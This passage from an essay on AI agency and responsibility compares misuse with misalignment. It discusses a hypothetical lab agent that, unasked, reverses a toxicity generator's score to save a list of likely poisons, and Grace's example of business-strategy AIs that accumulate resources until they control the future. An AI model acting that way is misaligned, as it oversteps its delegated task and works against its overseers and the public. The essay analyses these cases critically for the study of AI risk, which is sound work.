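One critic found the argument frustrating because they saw it as an intuition with an elaborate explanation added afterwards. They also thought it implied that a system's agency is unrelated to its optimization power, which they considered false on any reasonable definition of the two. The criticism has some merit. The route from a short script to a catastrophe depends on a lot of generated code working, and Veedrac admits that such code is fragile. The story shows that the route is conceivable but gives no reason to think it likely.

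The first step is more convincing, and it is enough to cast doubt on the idea of a person and a tool as a pair. A few lines of code gave the text predictor a goal, a crude plan and a way to act, so Veedrac calls even the first script an agent. It probably fails the causal test, because it runs each idea once and never checks the results. If every order failed, it would continue down the list. To pass, it would need a step that reads the results and changes the plan in response.

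Engineers now routinely build AI agents for scientific work that can choose a target, run a molecule generator or another specialised program, read the scores and decide what to try next. The specialised program is as narrow as before, but a person no longer has to choose each target or interpret each result.

Suppose a laboratory asks such an agent to check how well its toxicity predictor works. The agent concludes that it needs harder examples, reverses the generator's score and saves a list of likely poisons to a server. The generator has done what it did for the drug company, but this time no person reversed the score. Because the agent set the generator's target, the combined system to examine is the agent and the generator. The laboratory delegated a job, and it may have been negligent in giving the agent that much freedom, but it did not misuse the system. If it would have objected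 to the list, it is one of the parties the combined system is misaligned with.

### Bob and the business adviser

Counting a person and an AI as one agent can hide a bargain between them when both have goals. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, who can buy an AI that plans business strategy. It will make his business thrive, but such AIs gradually accumulate resources, and they really value the nominal success of certain businesses. Bob suspects that in several hundred years they will control everything. He buys one anyway, much as companies run petrol vehicles while sincerely worrying about the climate.

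Grace asks whether the resulting worthless future is misuse, misalignment or an accident. It satisfies the AIs' values, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which suggests misuse. And the makers or legislators who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace answers that the harm needed both Bob's choice and the AI's values. The AI offered a deal in which Bob got a good business, the AI got the future, and everybody else lost.

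Whether Bob and his AI count as one agent depends largely on the AI's values. If Bob had instead bought a narrow optimizer that only forecast sales, he might still run his business badly or selfishly, but the program would not be accumulating anything for itself. The two could reasonably count as one agent with Bob's goals. That doesn't work for Bob and the strategist, because their goals differ and would eventually conflict. Treating them as one agent would hide that Bob's descendants lose as well.

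Bob's case is also structural by the single-actor test. If he refused the deal, his competitors would presumably accept it, and the future would be barely better. Grace expects this to be a natural way for an economy to destroy its future.

### Group agents and responsibility gaps

For companies, the older idea of group agency may work better than pairing a person with a tool. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that don't simply follow from those of its members. In an invented example of how this can happen, three managers agree that their insurer should treat forecasts as deadlines only if the forecasts are accurate for individual patients and patients are safe at home.

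| | Are the forecasts accurate? | Are patients safe at home? | Treat forecasts as deadlines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The managers would reject the policy two to one if they voted on it directly, but they would adopt it if they voted on each reason and followed the results. The insurer can then act for years on a position that most of its managers don't share.

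On this view, the insurer was an agent before it bought any software, and the predictor is one of its instruments. This makes it easier to hold the company responsible. But the view is of little use for a lone poisoner, who is not a group, or for landlords who share software but have no common way of making decisions. In these cases, the behavioural approach of Jørgensen and colleagues is more useful because it doesn't require members to understand or intend what they do together.

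Another alternative is to ask whether anyone can fairly be blamed, rather than look for an agent. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame them for something they could neither foresee nor control. Since nobody can sensibly blame the machine either, no one is responsible.

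Most narrow optimizers leave a smaller gap than this. The company behind the hospital score could have checked it for bias, and Facebook's managers could read their own researchers' memos. The gap is more worrying when the software does the planning. The laboratory whose agent filled a server with designs for poisons may honestly say it had no idea the agent would do that, though it chose to let an unpredictable system run a molecule generator.

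The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite failure, in which people blame the wrong person. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It is usually whoever was closest to the machine, even if they had little control over it. The Uber operator in Tempe partly fits this description. She was looking away from the road, but she hadn't designed the braking rules that relied on her.

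Treating a company and its optimizer as one agent can make it easier for managers to blame "the system" or the employee who approved its output. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, that employee could be the physician who signed a denial. A court would have to ask whether the physician had enough time and information to decide differently, and who had set those working conditions.
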